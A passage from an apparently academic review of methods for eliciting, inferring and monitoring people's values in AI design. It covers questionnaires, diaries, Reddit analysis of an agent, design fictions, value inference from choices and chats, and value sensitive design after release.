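To compare the three methods, the researchers translated the participants' words into the PVQ's ten values, counting "fun" as hedonism, for example, and "work-life balance" as self-direction. Most values then appeared in all three sources, but the sources differed in some way for every participant. Universalism was important to four people according to the PVQ, yet it was almost absent from what they photographed and said. A senior manager talked about results, recognition and pride, but achievement was not among his important values on the PVQ.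 Power ranked fourth on the PVQ for a man who had recently started a business, but his pictures and interview gave no sign of it, and he had turned down two contracts because they did not fit his idea of the company.

The scoring may explain some of the disagreement. A value counted as important if the person's average answer reached "somewhat like me", with no correction for people who say most of the portraits are like them. The business owner reached that level on seven values, while two other participants reached it on two or three. It may also be easier to agree with a portrait that describes universalism than to take a photograph that shows it.

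Six people are too few to show how often such methods disagree. The comparison still matters for measuring value change, because a team that used the PVQ before release and interviews afterwards would probably find differences even if nobody's values had changed.

Pommeranz and colleagues also designed a phone app and a website for asking people about their values in the moment. When something important happens, the user photographs it, labels it, records an emotion and judges whether the situation is good or bad. Giving a reason is optional. On the website, users review these moments and decide which ones a designer may see. The designer can then ask follow-up questions or present design options. Counsellors who advised the team recommended small, concrete steps and "why" questions, and warned against checklists.

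The team had built a first version of the app but not yet tested the complete tool. *Towards value-focused decision support systems* reports design guidelines for similar software, based on an online survey and a participatory study with only four people.

### A moving target

Most teams that elicit values for AI design don't go back to the same people. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research articles that reported using participatory methods. Teams elicited preferences or values in 68 of these projects, and in 57 of the 68 they engaged people only once.

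Some teams used participants' answers to train a model that then voted in their place. Delgado and colleagues call the preferences in such a model a "snapshot" of people's values at one time, and warn that it can become out of date.

They also interviewed 12 of the articles' authors. One, who had worked on an AI system for allocating resources, reported that many stakeholders had very different priorities by the end of the elicitation, and likened modelling such values to "trying to hit a moving target". A participant might begin by wanting resources close to home, then, after comparing pairs of options, wonder whether poverty and income should count too, since other people might care about them.

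This is one researcher's recollection, without figures, so we can't tell from it how common such shifts are. But it suggests that the questions can change people's priorities, because the comparisons gave participants new things to consider. The results would have been different if the researcher had stopped after the first few comparisons, though the later answers were probably better considered. A second round of questions can therefore reveal a change in priorities that the first round helped to cause.

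### A diary of answers that went wrong

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) combined a diary with workshops. Their 12 participants came from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, and used language models as research assistants. For two weeks they recorded moments when a model's answer did not fit the situation. Each entry covered what the person had asked for and why, where the answer went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

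The participants then met in four groups for about three hours. They discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which values were at stake. Arzberger and colleagues gave them a definition of values but no list, because a list might have suggested answers.

The entries led to more specific concerns than a general question about AI probably would have. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked how to protect people in a study from distress, and the model's response suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis went against the study's own approach. Participants named values such as research integrity, intellectual humility and methodological consistency, as well as broader ones such as sustainability and care for others.

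Participants also sketched ways to respond to a bad answer, such as a map showing which part of the world it drew on, or a slider for trading off one value against another. Several groups considered it legitimate to stop using the model for some tasks. A developer who sees only usage figures could easily mistake this for a lack of interest.

The diary links each concern to a particular answer, so researchers can check later what the person was judging. However, none of the four questions covered the model's version or what it had stored about the user. A diary of failures also provides little information about the values that a system serves well, and a few participants had no failures to report.

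The participants named the values only in the workshop, and they often found it hard to identify the value behind an irritating answer. The 12 people came from the researchers' academic networks and went through the procedure once. The study therefore demonstrates a way to ask people during use, but it does not show whether anyone's values changed.

### What OpenClaw users wrote unprompted

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use on a much larger scale, by analysing Reddit posts and comments rather than asking people questions. The posts were about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and does tasks requested through chat apps. The researchers collected about 1.1 million posts from the end of January to late April 2026 and filtered them down to 73,093 first-hand accounts. The language model GPT-5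 mini then identified the main value in each account, the part of the agent that value concerned and whether the agent had met it.

Of the 21 values in the scheme, 12 came from Friedman's list for information systems. The researchers added the other nine, including affordability and dependability, and these nine accounted for 60 per cent of the posts. A survey limited to the older list would have given users no direct way to say that an agent costs too much. But some of the nine overlap with older values, and many posts about dependability would probably have been counted under trust.

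The agent met the value in 54.6 per cent of all posts. It did so in 67.7 per cent of posts that described how well a task had gone, but in only 29.4 per cent of those that described supervising the agent and 10.7 per cent of those that described risks. Many complaints were about limits that users set on the agent, such as how much it could spend, which files it could access and when it had to ask for approval. Ma and colleagues use the term "value-sensitive delegation" for the link between a value and such a limit. The concept also covers when the user can still change the limit.

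Someone who values control may be happy with one form of it and annoyed by another. Users were generally content to set a rule beforehand or review the work afterwards, but disliked requests that interrupted a task. One user wrote that their computer kept asking permission for things they had told the agent to do, and suspected they had set it up wrongly. A survey that only asked whether control matters would miss this difference.

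People who write about an agent on Reddit are not typical users, and one enthusiastic or angry person could write many posts. Ma and colleagues counted posts, not people, so the figures can't show whether anyone changed their mind over the three months. The figures also can't show what users cared about but didn't mention, and any estimate made without asking people has this problem. Human coders mostly agreed with the model's labels on a sample of 400 posts. But they had seen the labels before deciding, and the researchers had used the same sample to refine the coding scheme.

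### Asking about behaviour that does not exist yet

Diaries and posts cover only what a system already does. To ask about a future feature, researchers can use participatory design fictions, which are unfinished stories that participants complete. In one story from *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, two parents who are returning to work order a robot nanny online. They copy their friends' specifications and begin to adjust the robot's personality, skin colour and gender. The story then leaves a gap for the participant to fill.

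Six volunteers and one workshop group tried this approach. In interviews, participants explained their choices. When they wrote alone, they said more about what happened afterwards. The workshop group listed the options the robot shop should offer, so its members did not have to agree on a single robot.

Some of the wishes matched familiar values. For example, participants wanted a punctual robot that never had accidents, which the researchers classed as accountability. Other wishes were specific to childcare, such as keeping up the family's language and habits. A second story asked whether the owner of an apple orchard should use robot pickers or migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice, and one suggestion was to have people pick the most expensive varieties and robots pick the rest.

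Answers like these can expose badly framed questions and reveal concerns before a developer has built anything. They are much less reliable for predicting how people will behave. A parent may write that the robot must never record the child, but feel differently after a fall that nobody saw. The story also describes only one robot, whereas a personalised robot might behave differently in each family. If professional designers struggle to imagine how their own values might change, other participants are unlikely to find it easier.

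A team could test such forecasts by giving users a story about a planned feature before an update, recording their judgements, and asking the same people again a month after release. If users still held most of their objections, the team would have reason to take responses to the next set of stories seriously. If the objections had disappeared, the team would still have to find out whether they had been unfounded or the users had changed.

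### Letting people judge each other's copies

Asking people again doesn't by itself show why their answers changed. In the model, a single rating depends on the person (P), the version (V), the tailoring (T) and noise (e). A crossed design separates these by having each participant judge their own copy of the assistant, a default copy without personal data and a copy tailored to another user. Participants repeat this for several versions.

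| Comparison | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| One person rates their own copy and the default copy | Tailoring |
| The owner and a stranger rate the same tailored copy | Whether the copy is good in general or suits its owner |
| One person rates the default copies of two versions on the same day | The update |
| One person rates the same stored answers twice in quick succession | Noise |
| One person rates the same stored answers several months apart | A change in the person |

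Comparing ratings of a stranger's copy with ratings of the participant's own copy helps show how much of the gain over the default comes from tailoring to that participant. Suppose participants give the default copy an average of 4.8 out of 7, a stranger's copy 5.1 and their own copy 5.4. Their own copy scores 0.6 points higher than the default, but the stranger's copy achieves half of that gain, perhaps because tailored copies give longer or warmer answers.

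Researchers can use the same comparison to split the variance of T, which was 0.6 in the invented example, into two parts. If they match copies and strangers at random, the owner's and the stranger's ratings of a copy have only the copy's general quality in common. If the covariance between these ratings is 0.2, then 0.2 of the variance reflects differences in quality that anyone would notice, and the remaining 0.4 reflects how well the copies suit their owners. Designers should look for faulty copies to reduce the first part, and find out what the system has misunderstood about particular people to reduce the second.

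V is harder to estimate because each version counts as only one observation, however many people rate it. If four versions are independent and their effects are normally distributed, an estimated variance of 0.4 is compatible with a true variance anywhere from about 0.13 to 5.6. A study of four versions can detect a large difference between two of them, but it can't establish how much updates usually matter.

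To measure noise, researchers need to repeat a question while everything else stays the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a suitable procedure, in which participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, deciding each time which of two patients should receive a kidney. Only the order of presentation varied.

Stored answers let researchers check whether a person rates the same answers differently over time, which the original model doesn't allow. If someone rates a set of answers 5 for privacy in January and rates the same set 3 in June, an update or new memory can't explain the difference. A bad mood or a new reading of the question still could, so researchers would have to ask why the rating changed. They would also need to save the answers at the start, because the developer may have withdrawn the old version by June.

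The two closest studies include only parts of this design, though someone may have run all of it elsewhere. In the comparison by Kirk and colleagues, no participant judged a model tailored to another participant. *AI and My Values* included responses based on reversed and random values, which resemble responses from a stranger's copy. Neither study followed one product through several updates.

In the full design, each participant judges three copies of each of four versions, which makes 12 judgements, or 24 if they repeat each one once. At ten minutes per judgement, 24 would take four hours. Researchers can reduce this time by having everyone judge their own copy and the default each time, and a stranger's copy only once. They should also hide which copy is which, although participants will recognise their own if it mentions personal details.

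### What repeated questions cost

People get tired of answering repeated questions. Sending questions to participants' phones throughout the day interrupts them, and Pommeranz and colleagues warn that boredom leads people to ignore the prompts. The researcher on the resource-allocation project told Delgado and colleagues that people could not keep voting a hundred times a day. If 90 per cent of participants return for each new round, 73 per cent of the original group are left in the fourth.

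Drop-out can also look like improvement. Suppose 50 users rate an assistant 6 and another 50 rate it 3, for an average of 4.5. If 20 of the dissatisfied users leave before the next round, the average rises to 4.9 although nobody has changed their rating. Researchers should therefore compare ratings only from people who answered both times, and try to ask those who left why they stopped using the assistant.

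Showing participants their own data can help keep them in a study. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a field study in which this raised response rates by 23 per cent. But seeing a chart of their own values may lead participants to think about those values differently, which could change their answers.

The questions can have a similar effect. *Designing for self-reflection on values for improved life decision* draws on research that found people construct their preferences while making a decision. A question may therefore help form a view the person did not have before. Lee and Law want to help people reflect on their values, and a change in those values is often their aim, but an elicitation study needs to avoid such a change or at least detect it.

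In one of Lee and Law's studies, participants answered questions about their values before and after watching a documentary on climate change. Two weeks later, those who had reflected more deeply reported significantly more changes in behaviour, such as buying less meat. They may already have been more willing to change, and the study relied on self-reports. Even so, the finding gives researchers a reason to check whether their questions are having an effect. They could randomly assign people to answer either every month or only at the end. If the two groups' final answers differed, the monthly questions would be a likely cause, unless drop-out had made the groups different.

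Asking less often helps with both fatigue and influence. Arzberger and colleagues suggest involving users mainly when the stakes are high or the system has violated their expectations, and keeping participation optional. This spares people effort but over-represents bad moments, so a study of ordinary use also needs some questions at random times.

Finally, questions asked during use can expose private information. Pommeranz and colleagues considered detecting important moments from a phone's location, long calls and messages to a favourite contact. Photographs may show colleagues or children who never agreed to take part. In the crossed design, a copy tailored to someone with debts or an illness might also mention those details to the stranger judging it.

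Researchers could limit this exposure by giving each copy the same few harmless prompts and letting its owner remove answers before anyone else sees them. The stranger would then judge only the edited selection, so the owner would have to rate the same selection for a fair comparison. A copy built from an invented profile would avoid the exposure entirely, but it would have no owner whose rating could be compared with the stranger's.

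## Inferring values from conversations and choices

Asking people about their values takes up their time and can change their answers. Value inference uses material that people produce anyway, such as chats, settings and purchases, so researchers can repeat the analysis after every update without another questionnaire. But they have to work out which values the behaviour reflects.

### From behaviour to a ranking

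*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps: identifying the values that matter in a particular setting, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating the individual rankings into one for the group. The paper proposes starting from both what people do and the reasons they give for it, because questionnaires often produce incomplete or hypothetical answers and an action alone can fit several values.

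As an invented example, suppose a library has an AI assistant that recommends books, and five readers have used it for a month.

Researchers identify the values by looking at how the five users changed their settings and what they wrote about the assistant. Variety, privacy and convenience keep coming up. A general list such as Schwartz's would include many values that have little to do with borrowing books. People's priorities also depend on the situation. For instance, someone who normally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. Liscio and colleagues want a representative group of stakeholders to help draw up the list, and researchers to update it over time.

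The researchers then estimate each reader's ranking. For Maria, they put variety first, privacy second and convenience last. She has switched off the assistant's access to her borrowing history, which on its own suggests privacy comes first, but she wrote that the assistant kept offering her crime novels and added only in passing that her history was nobody's business. Suppose two other readers share Maria's ranking and the remaining two have the reverse.

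How to combine the five rankings depends on what the library considers fair. In the table, a disagreement is a pair of values that the group ranking puts in the opposite order from a reader's own ranking.

| Group ranking | Maria and the two who agree with her | The other two readers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, privacy, convenience | 0 each | 3 each | 6 |
| Privacy, variety, convenience | 1 each | 2 each | 7 |

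A utilitarian rule minimises total disagreement and selects the majority's ranking, while an egalitarian rule minimises the disagreement of the reader who disagrees most. Several rankings meet the egalitarian criterion, including the one that puts privacy first, even though none of the five readers puts it first. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single consensus may represent nobody, and suggest computing a separate one for each cluster of similar people. One reader who exaggerates can also change the egalitarian rule's result.

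If someone's estimated ranking differs a lot from the group's, Liscio and colleagues want a software agent to investigate. The list may lack a value the person cares about, the analysis may have misread their behaviour, or the person may dispute that they differ from the group. The agent would ask concrete questions, such as why the person voted for a particular proposal. So even this framework, which its designers have not tested as a whole, relies on asking people as well as on inference.

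### When choices and reasons conflict

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tested ways to estimate how individuals rank values. They used a 2020 survey in which the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted residents about energy policy. The 1,376 participants distributed 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead, leaving the matter to residents or investing in energy storage. 876 of them also wrote at least one reason, for a total of 3,229. Annotators had already labelled the values in these reasons, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent values.

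A value counted as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons for that option mentioned it. Each resident's score for a value was the sum of the points they gave to the options it was relevant to.

Suppose a resident gives 40 points to storage, 30 to leaving energy to the market and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. Storage counts towards cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination. She explains only her choice of storage, writing that residents should be able to decide for themselves. One of the methods then stops counting her storage points towards cost-effectiveness and nature, which had both ranked above self-determination.

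| Value | Score from choices | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 30 |
| Self-determination | 40 | 40 |
| Leadership | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperation | 30 | 30 |

Self-determination moves from third place to second. The method relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when making decisions. The method therefore assumes that she would have mentioned nature if it had influenced her choice of storage. But people leave out what seems obvious to them, so a written comment may not include every reason. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt also argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning, in which case people may think of their reasons afterwards. Liscio and colleagues set this possibility aside and treat valuing as deliberation.

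They compared five methods:

- using only the choices;
- using only the reasons, by counting how often a resident mentions each value;
- using the reasons to break ties between values with equal scores from the choices;
- letting the reasons override the choices, as in the example;
- comparing the reasons for different options. If a resident justifies one option by leadership and another by self-determination, neither option counts towards the value named only for the other.

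They also applied the last three methods in sequence. To judge the results, two evaluators read residents' choices and reasons and decided which of two values mattered more to each resident. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used only choices. The method that used only reasons did almost as well as the combined one.

Part of this gain comes from the choices-only method's poor performance, which the relevance rule helps to explain. The two most popular options received more than half of the points, but they counted towards all five values and so did nothing to separate them. Cost-effectiveness counted for all six options, so it came first for every resident whatever they chose. Nobody asked the residents to rank the values themselves, and the evaluators judged only pairs of values on which the methods had disagreed. The evaluators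 agreed with each other on just 122 of the 269 pairs that both judged.

When a person's choices conflict with the reasons they give, the software may have mislabelled a reason, or the person may be inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues proposed asking the residents with the largest conflicts whether their reasons had been labelled correctly, then using the corrections to train the language model that labels values in text. They simulated this by using the annotators' existing labels as the residents' replies, starting with 10 per cent of participants and adding about 5 per cent in each round.

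Choosing the residents with the largest conflicts was not clearly better than choosing residents at random, or than choosing the reasons for which the model's predictions were least certain. With all three strategies, the model came close to its best performance after training on about 30 per cent of the reasons. Liscio and colleagues suggest that the estimated rankings depended mainly on how many reasons the model labelled correctly, regardless of who wrote them. Large conflicts were also too common to be informative, as a resident's two rankings were on average 8 apart on a scale from 0 to 20.

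The strategy also tended to select residents who had written little. When someone gives only one reason, their reasons-only ranking is mostly ties, so it differs a good deal from their choices-only ranking even if they are perfectly consistent. The simulation can't show how real residents would have replied, or whether the question would have led them to change their choices.

### Profiles from a month of chat

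*AI and My Values* showed people what software had inferred about them. Twenty participants in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that acted as a friend, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions did not mention values. The participants also completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). A language model then used each participant's chats to predict their answers to the same items.

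The model gave the same answer as the participant on 30 per cent of items and came within one point on 64 per cent. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered 5 on the six-point scale would be within one point of every 4, 5 and 6. For freedom of thought, one of the 19 values in this version of the PVQ, the model came within one point 75 per cent of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.01, where 1 is perfect. This agreement was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

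When participants compared charts of the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the profile from their questionnaire and five preferred the one from their chats. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another said that she tended to choose answers in the middle. So the questionnaire caused some of the differences between the profiles.

Participants also rated answers that a model wrote in their name. On questions they had supplied themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 for being "like me", compared with 4.62 for answers based on their questionnaire scores and 2.27 for answers based on reversed values. Nineteen questionnaire scores were therefore nearly as useful for this purpose as a month of conversation. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values.

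Some of the model's mistakes came from inferring too much from what participants said in a chat, or from what they didn't mention. It cited one participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. Another participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. The researchers acknowledge that several participants changed how they saw themselves after reading such explanations. If those participants took the questionnaire again, their answers would probably be closer to the model's profile, even though the inference had not become more accurate.

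### The case for a stable profile

A developer might not need to keep inferring users' values or asking about them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adopt the idea from Schwartz's theory that values are stable and apply across situations. If that is right, one questionnaire could guide an assistant's answers to questions nobody anticipated.

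They started with PVQ results from 959 people in the United States and selected 152 very different profiles. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict. For each request, a model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

s = u × r

where r is the relevance and u is the person's centred PVQ score, so that a positive u means the value matters more to this person than their own average. The system aims for the two values with the highest s. Suppose someone asks whether to take a better job far away from an ill parent:

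| Value | Score (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Care for people close to them | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Personal security | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The answer should emphasise achievement and care. It should leave out nature, this person's highest value, and play down security.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested three ways of getting a model to do this. Targeted prompting names the selected values in the prompt. Activation steering also pushes the model's internal calculations in a direction associated with each value while it writes. LoRA-DPO trains a small add-on to the model for each value and uses it with the targeted prompt. Other language models judged how well the order of the values in each answer matched the person's profile, and rated how logical the answer was from 1 to 5. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B,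 a small open model.

| What the model received | Correlation with profile | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompt and trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts barely helped, and a few relevant values worked better than the full profile. The two strongest methods made the answers less logical, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. Human raters scored answers from the trained add-ons 3.88 for logic, compared with 4.10 for unpersonalised answers. The methods worked less well for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect these priorities conflict with the model's cautious, considerate defaults.

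Human readers saw only a small effect from the targeted prompt, rating the selected values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale than in unpersonalised answers. They did not make this comparison for the two stronger methods.

These results reasonably support reusing a profile, especially since people's broad value rankings seem fairly stable. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not follow anyone over time to test that stability. They also measured whether a model expresses the values it is told to express, which is different from whether users find the advice better. A stable profile could spare people repeated questions about their broad priorities, but designers would still have to ask what those priorities mean for a new feature.

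### Values found in a model's answers

Researchers can also infer values from the model's side of a conversation. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models and found 3,307 values that the models' responses stated or demonstrated. Anthropic's post about the study gives the example of a parent who asks for tips on looking after a new baby. The answer may emphasise caution and safety, or convenience and practicality.

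These are expressed values, measured in ordinary use rather than with questionnaires or invented scenarios. They do not show what users value. Much of the text in a company's chat logs comes from the model, but a count of the values in those logs could easily be mistaken for a measure of what its customers value.

The analysis is also poorly suited to following one user over time. AI News' *How does AI judge* reports that the system removes personally identifiable information before language models summarise the conversations and extract the values. This protects users, but it makes it hard to tell whether someone's values have changed.

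### Behaviour that the system has shaped

Researchers who study only the user's side still face a problem, because the system influences what users do. If a news app shows a new reader eight celebrity stories and two political ones, she might open half of each kind. A profile based on her clicks would then put celebrities at 80 per cent of her interest, which is just the share of celebrity stories she was shown. If the app responds by showing her nine celebrity stories out of ten and she still opens half of each kind, the figure will rise to 90 per cent. The data appear to confirm the profile more strongly each time, although the reader hasn't changed.

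In this simple case, researchers can correct the error by dividing the clicks on each kind of story by the number shown, which gives 50 per cent for both. This requires records of what the app displayed, which outsiders rarely have. The correction also fails once the app stops showing political stories, because users then have none to click on or skip.

Chatbots create the same circularity when they help to choose the subject. Day was instructed to bring up new topics, so some of what participants revealed about themselves depended on what it asked. An assistant tailored to a value profile could make this worse. If it assumes that a user values achievement, it may discuss a job offer in terms of success, and the user will probably reply in the same terms. A model that analyses the conversation will then find further evidence that the user values achievement.

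Researchers could reduce this effect by counting only values that the user raises before the assistant does. They could also give users an untailored assistant for a small, random share of conversations and compare the results. If the tailored conversations contain much more talk of achievement, the tailoring probably causes some of it.

### Habits that people do not endorse

A choice is also weak evidence of whether the person approves of it. Someone who watches short videos until one in the morning may love them or may wish every night that they had gone to bed, and the viewing record is the same either way.

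A known problem with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out what people want from what they do, is that it depends on an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Mindermann and Armstrong argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's goals and how rationally they act on them. For example, two people might watch the same videos late at night, one because they like them a lot and the other because they have trouble stopping, though they value sleep. Another year of viewing data would not distinguish them.

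Asking for a reason helps if the viewer says they can't put the phone down. Sometimes, though, it is unclear whether words or behaviour should count for more. In *AI and My Values*, one participant rated herself 5 for caring about nature, and the model rated her 2. She found the difference fair because she cares a lot but does little about it. If a value is something a person considers important, her own answer is better evidence of her values, and the model's score is closer to a description of her conduct. Another participant thought his chats had revealed a wish to be rich that he had been talking himself out of, so his questionnaire answers may have been less candid than his chats. Researchers can show people such a discrepancy and ask which version they stand by.

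### People who leave no data

People who don't use a system don't appear in its logs, and they may have stayed away because of their values. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people put privacy first. If half of those 400 refuse to use an assistant and everyone else uses it, 200 of the 800 users put privacy first. An analysis of the logs would find 25 per cent instead of 40, and collecting more conversations from the same users would not correct the error.

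The data on some users can also be incomplete. In the Dutch energy survey, 36 per cent of participants gave no reasons, so methods that depend on reasons could not be used for them. Liscio and colleagues mention that software may need adjusting before it can estimate the values of people who write in a minority language.

Indirect stakeholders usually appear only in what others write about them. A loan applicant has no chat history with the bank's assistant, although an employee may have typed several paragraphs about the application. Participants in *AI and My Values* told Day about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits. A model could build a profile of the mother from such remarks, but it would reflect her child's view of her, and she would have no chance to correct it. Interviews and surveys that include non-users are still the only direct way to learn what these people value.

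### Consent and privacy

Someone who agrees to chat with an assistant has not necessarily agreed to let a company work out their values. In their 2023 framework, Liscio and colleagues say that stakeholders must consent to the inference and be able to challenge its results. Most participants in *AI and My Values* were comfortable seeing an analysis of their own conversations, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. The paper recommends that people be able to see and limit what a system infers about them, and to withdraw their permission. These safeguards don't protect the mother, because her child can't consent for her.

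Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat value profiles as sensitive personal data. They did not publish their participants' profiles because the participants' consent did not cover publication. They warn that advice matching a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so an advertiser or political campaign could use the profile to influence that person. They recommend telling users when an answer is tailored to their values.

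Showing people their inferred value profiles is fair to them, but it can also persuade them that the profiles are right. Researchers should therefore ask people to rank their own values first. They can then show them the inferred ranking, with the messages or choices behind it, and let them correct or delete it. If someone accepts an inferred ranking that contradicts their own, the researchers can ask what changed their mind.

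## Monitoring and revising values after release

A team that keeps asking people about their values, or infers those values from chats, may find that its system no longer fits what people care about. The team then has to decide what to change and who should have a say. Researchers have proposed several procedures for this, many of which extend value sensitive design (VSD).

### How learning can remove a designed value

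Umbrello and van de Poel argue that machine learning can "disembody" the values that designers built into a system. The designers give the system properties that support a value, but what the system learns then undoes that support. Their example is an imaginary tax department whose designers have already excluded ethnicity and postcode from the inputs to avoid bias.

The department uses a neural network that takes in facts about a tax return, such as the amount owed and any past suspicion of fraud, and outputs yes or no to extra scrutiny. Training sets the weight of each connection in the network. If the department trains it on the decisions of experienced inspectors, it can pick up their prejudices. The department could instead train it on which investigations uncovered fraud, but the network might still combine harmless-looking inputs into what amounts to a biased rule. Nobody wrote that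 rule, and inspecting the network may not reveal it.

The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Umbrello and van de Poel also mention a partial remedy, training the network for fairness as well as for detecting fraud. Some of the bias in their example would be present on the day of release, so better testing beforehand might catch it. Monitoring matters most if the network keeps learning. A network that the department freezes before release can't unlearn a value, although its decisions may still become less fair as taxpayers' circumstances change.

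### A modified VSD, applied to a pandemic app

Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to value sensitive design (VSD). One is to add seven principles that Floridi and colleagues proposed for AI meant to benefit society. The principles include releasing a system in small, testable steps and fitting explanations to the person who receives them. Designers use them to turn abstract values into technical requirements.

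Another change separates the values a design promotes from those it respects. Promoted values come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the design should serve them as far as possible. Respected values are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and they limit which designs are acceptable. In the tax example, catching more fraud would not make up for a biased selection of returns.

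A final proposed change extends value sensitive design (VSD) to the whole life of the product. The team watches for unintended effects after release and starts another round of design if it finds any.

They illustrate the method with Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute released in April 2020. They call it a contact-tracing app, but by their own description it collected data such as resting heart rate and sleep to map likely infections by postcode. Some of the risks they discuss apply instead to apps that trace individuals.

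The analysis begins with the context, a health emergency in which people also wanted to go back to work. The promoted value is health, but the designers also have to consider the four respected values and concerns specific to the case. Scholars warned that employers or public transport might begin to require a voluntary app, and that people might then switch off their phones to hide their contacts. Sixty Dutch experts warned in an open letter that a tracing app could make people feel safe enough to stop keeping their distance.

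Designers can address some of these concerns with technical requirements. To prevent harm, for example, they can protect privacy by replacing names with pseudonyms, storing data on the phone and deleting it after a set time. But these measures would not stop users from standing closer together. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trials of increasing size, as with new medicines, in which the team studies people's behaviour as well as the software. If a trial reveals a new value at stake, the design process starts again. The German institute released its app directly because of the emergency.

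Umbrello and van de Poel carried out a paper exercise on an app that others had already built. They did not interview its users or measure its effects, and they do not specify what result should trigger a redesign or who would order one.

### The Glass Box

The Glass Box framework is more specific about what to monitor. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, describe three stages. (This is Virginia Dignum, not the Frank Dignum who wrote with Tzeng.)

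- In the interpretation stage, before deployment, people turn an abstract value into a norm and then into requirements for what goes into the system and what comes out. Human control over a weapon might become the norm that a person approves every strike, and then the requirement that the log contains an approval before each one.
- In the observation stage, they check whether the system meets these requirements, without having to know how it works inside.
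- In the review stage, after deployment, an oversight body can hold those responsible to account. Its findings feed into the interpretation stage for the next deployment.

Because the requirements concern behaviour, a team can keep checking them after an update. But it will miss any problem that nobody thought to write a requirement for.

Verdiesen and Dignum carried out the value elicitation with which the interpretation stage begins. They recruited 14 experts from the military, government, research, industry and a non-governmental organisation, and held two online sessions. The experts read about an armed drone protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres from the soldiers. The experts ranked six options from most to least acceptable:

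- A: the drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them;
- B: it recognises the weapons and asks permission to fire;
- C: it recognises the weapons and fires automatically;
- D: it also identifies the three people as members of an opposing group, with 99 per cent confidence, and fires automatically;
- E: it identifies them as in D, but asks the commander for permission;
- F: none of these is acceptable.

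Each expert wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option, then ranked the options. They then marked which values were relevant to each option, discussed the values as a group and ranked the options again. Twelve experts provided usable results. Their combined ranking was A, B, E, C, D, F before the discussion and A, B, E, D, C, F after it, so C and D, the two options in which the drone fires without permission, changed places.

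Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. Most participants said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to, and Verdiesen and Dignum take this as a sign that some changed it unconsciously. The evidence is weak. No comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion, so ordinary inconsistency could explain why two options swapped places. With 12 people, one or two different answers might be enough to reverse two options with similar scores. The top three options kept their places, and in all three a person decides whether to fire.

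The discussion was more informative. A computer-vision expert found 99 per cent confidence too uncertain, while military staff thought it made the system more reliable. If a team had turned "reliability" into a requirement of 99 per cent confidence, it would have satisfied the military staff but not the expert. Participants also named ten values missing from the list of 16, including precaution and the mental health of the troops.

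### What later proposals add

Many researchers now agree that value elicitation should continue after release. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process. Proposals differ on what a team should do.

Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, object that VSD concentrates on the time before release. They set out five requirements for systems whose acceptance depends on fitting people's values, such as credit scoring or health tracking. A team would have to:

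- group stakeholders by their values and revise the groups when necessary;
- record what each value means here, and link it to design decisions, parts of the system and outcomes;
- negotiate conflicts between values with stakeholders, and document the compromises;
- measure how the system's behaviour realises the values, and ask affected people whether they agree;
- let stakeholders revise all of this after release.

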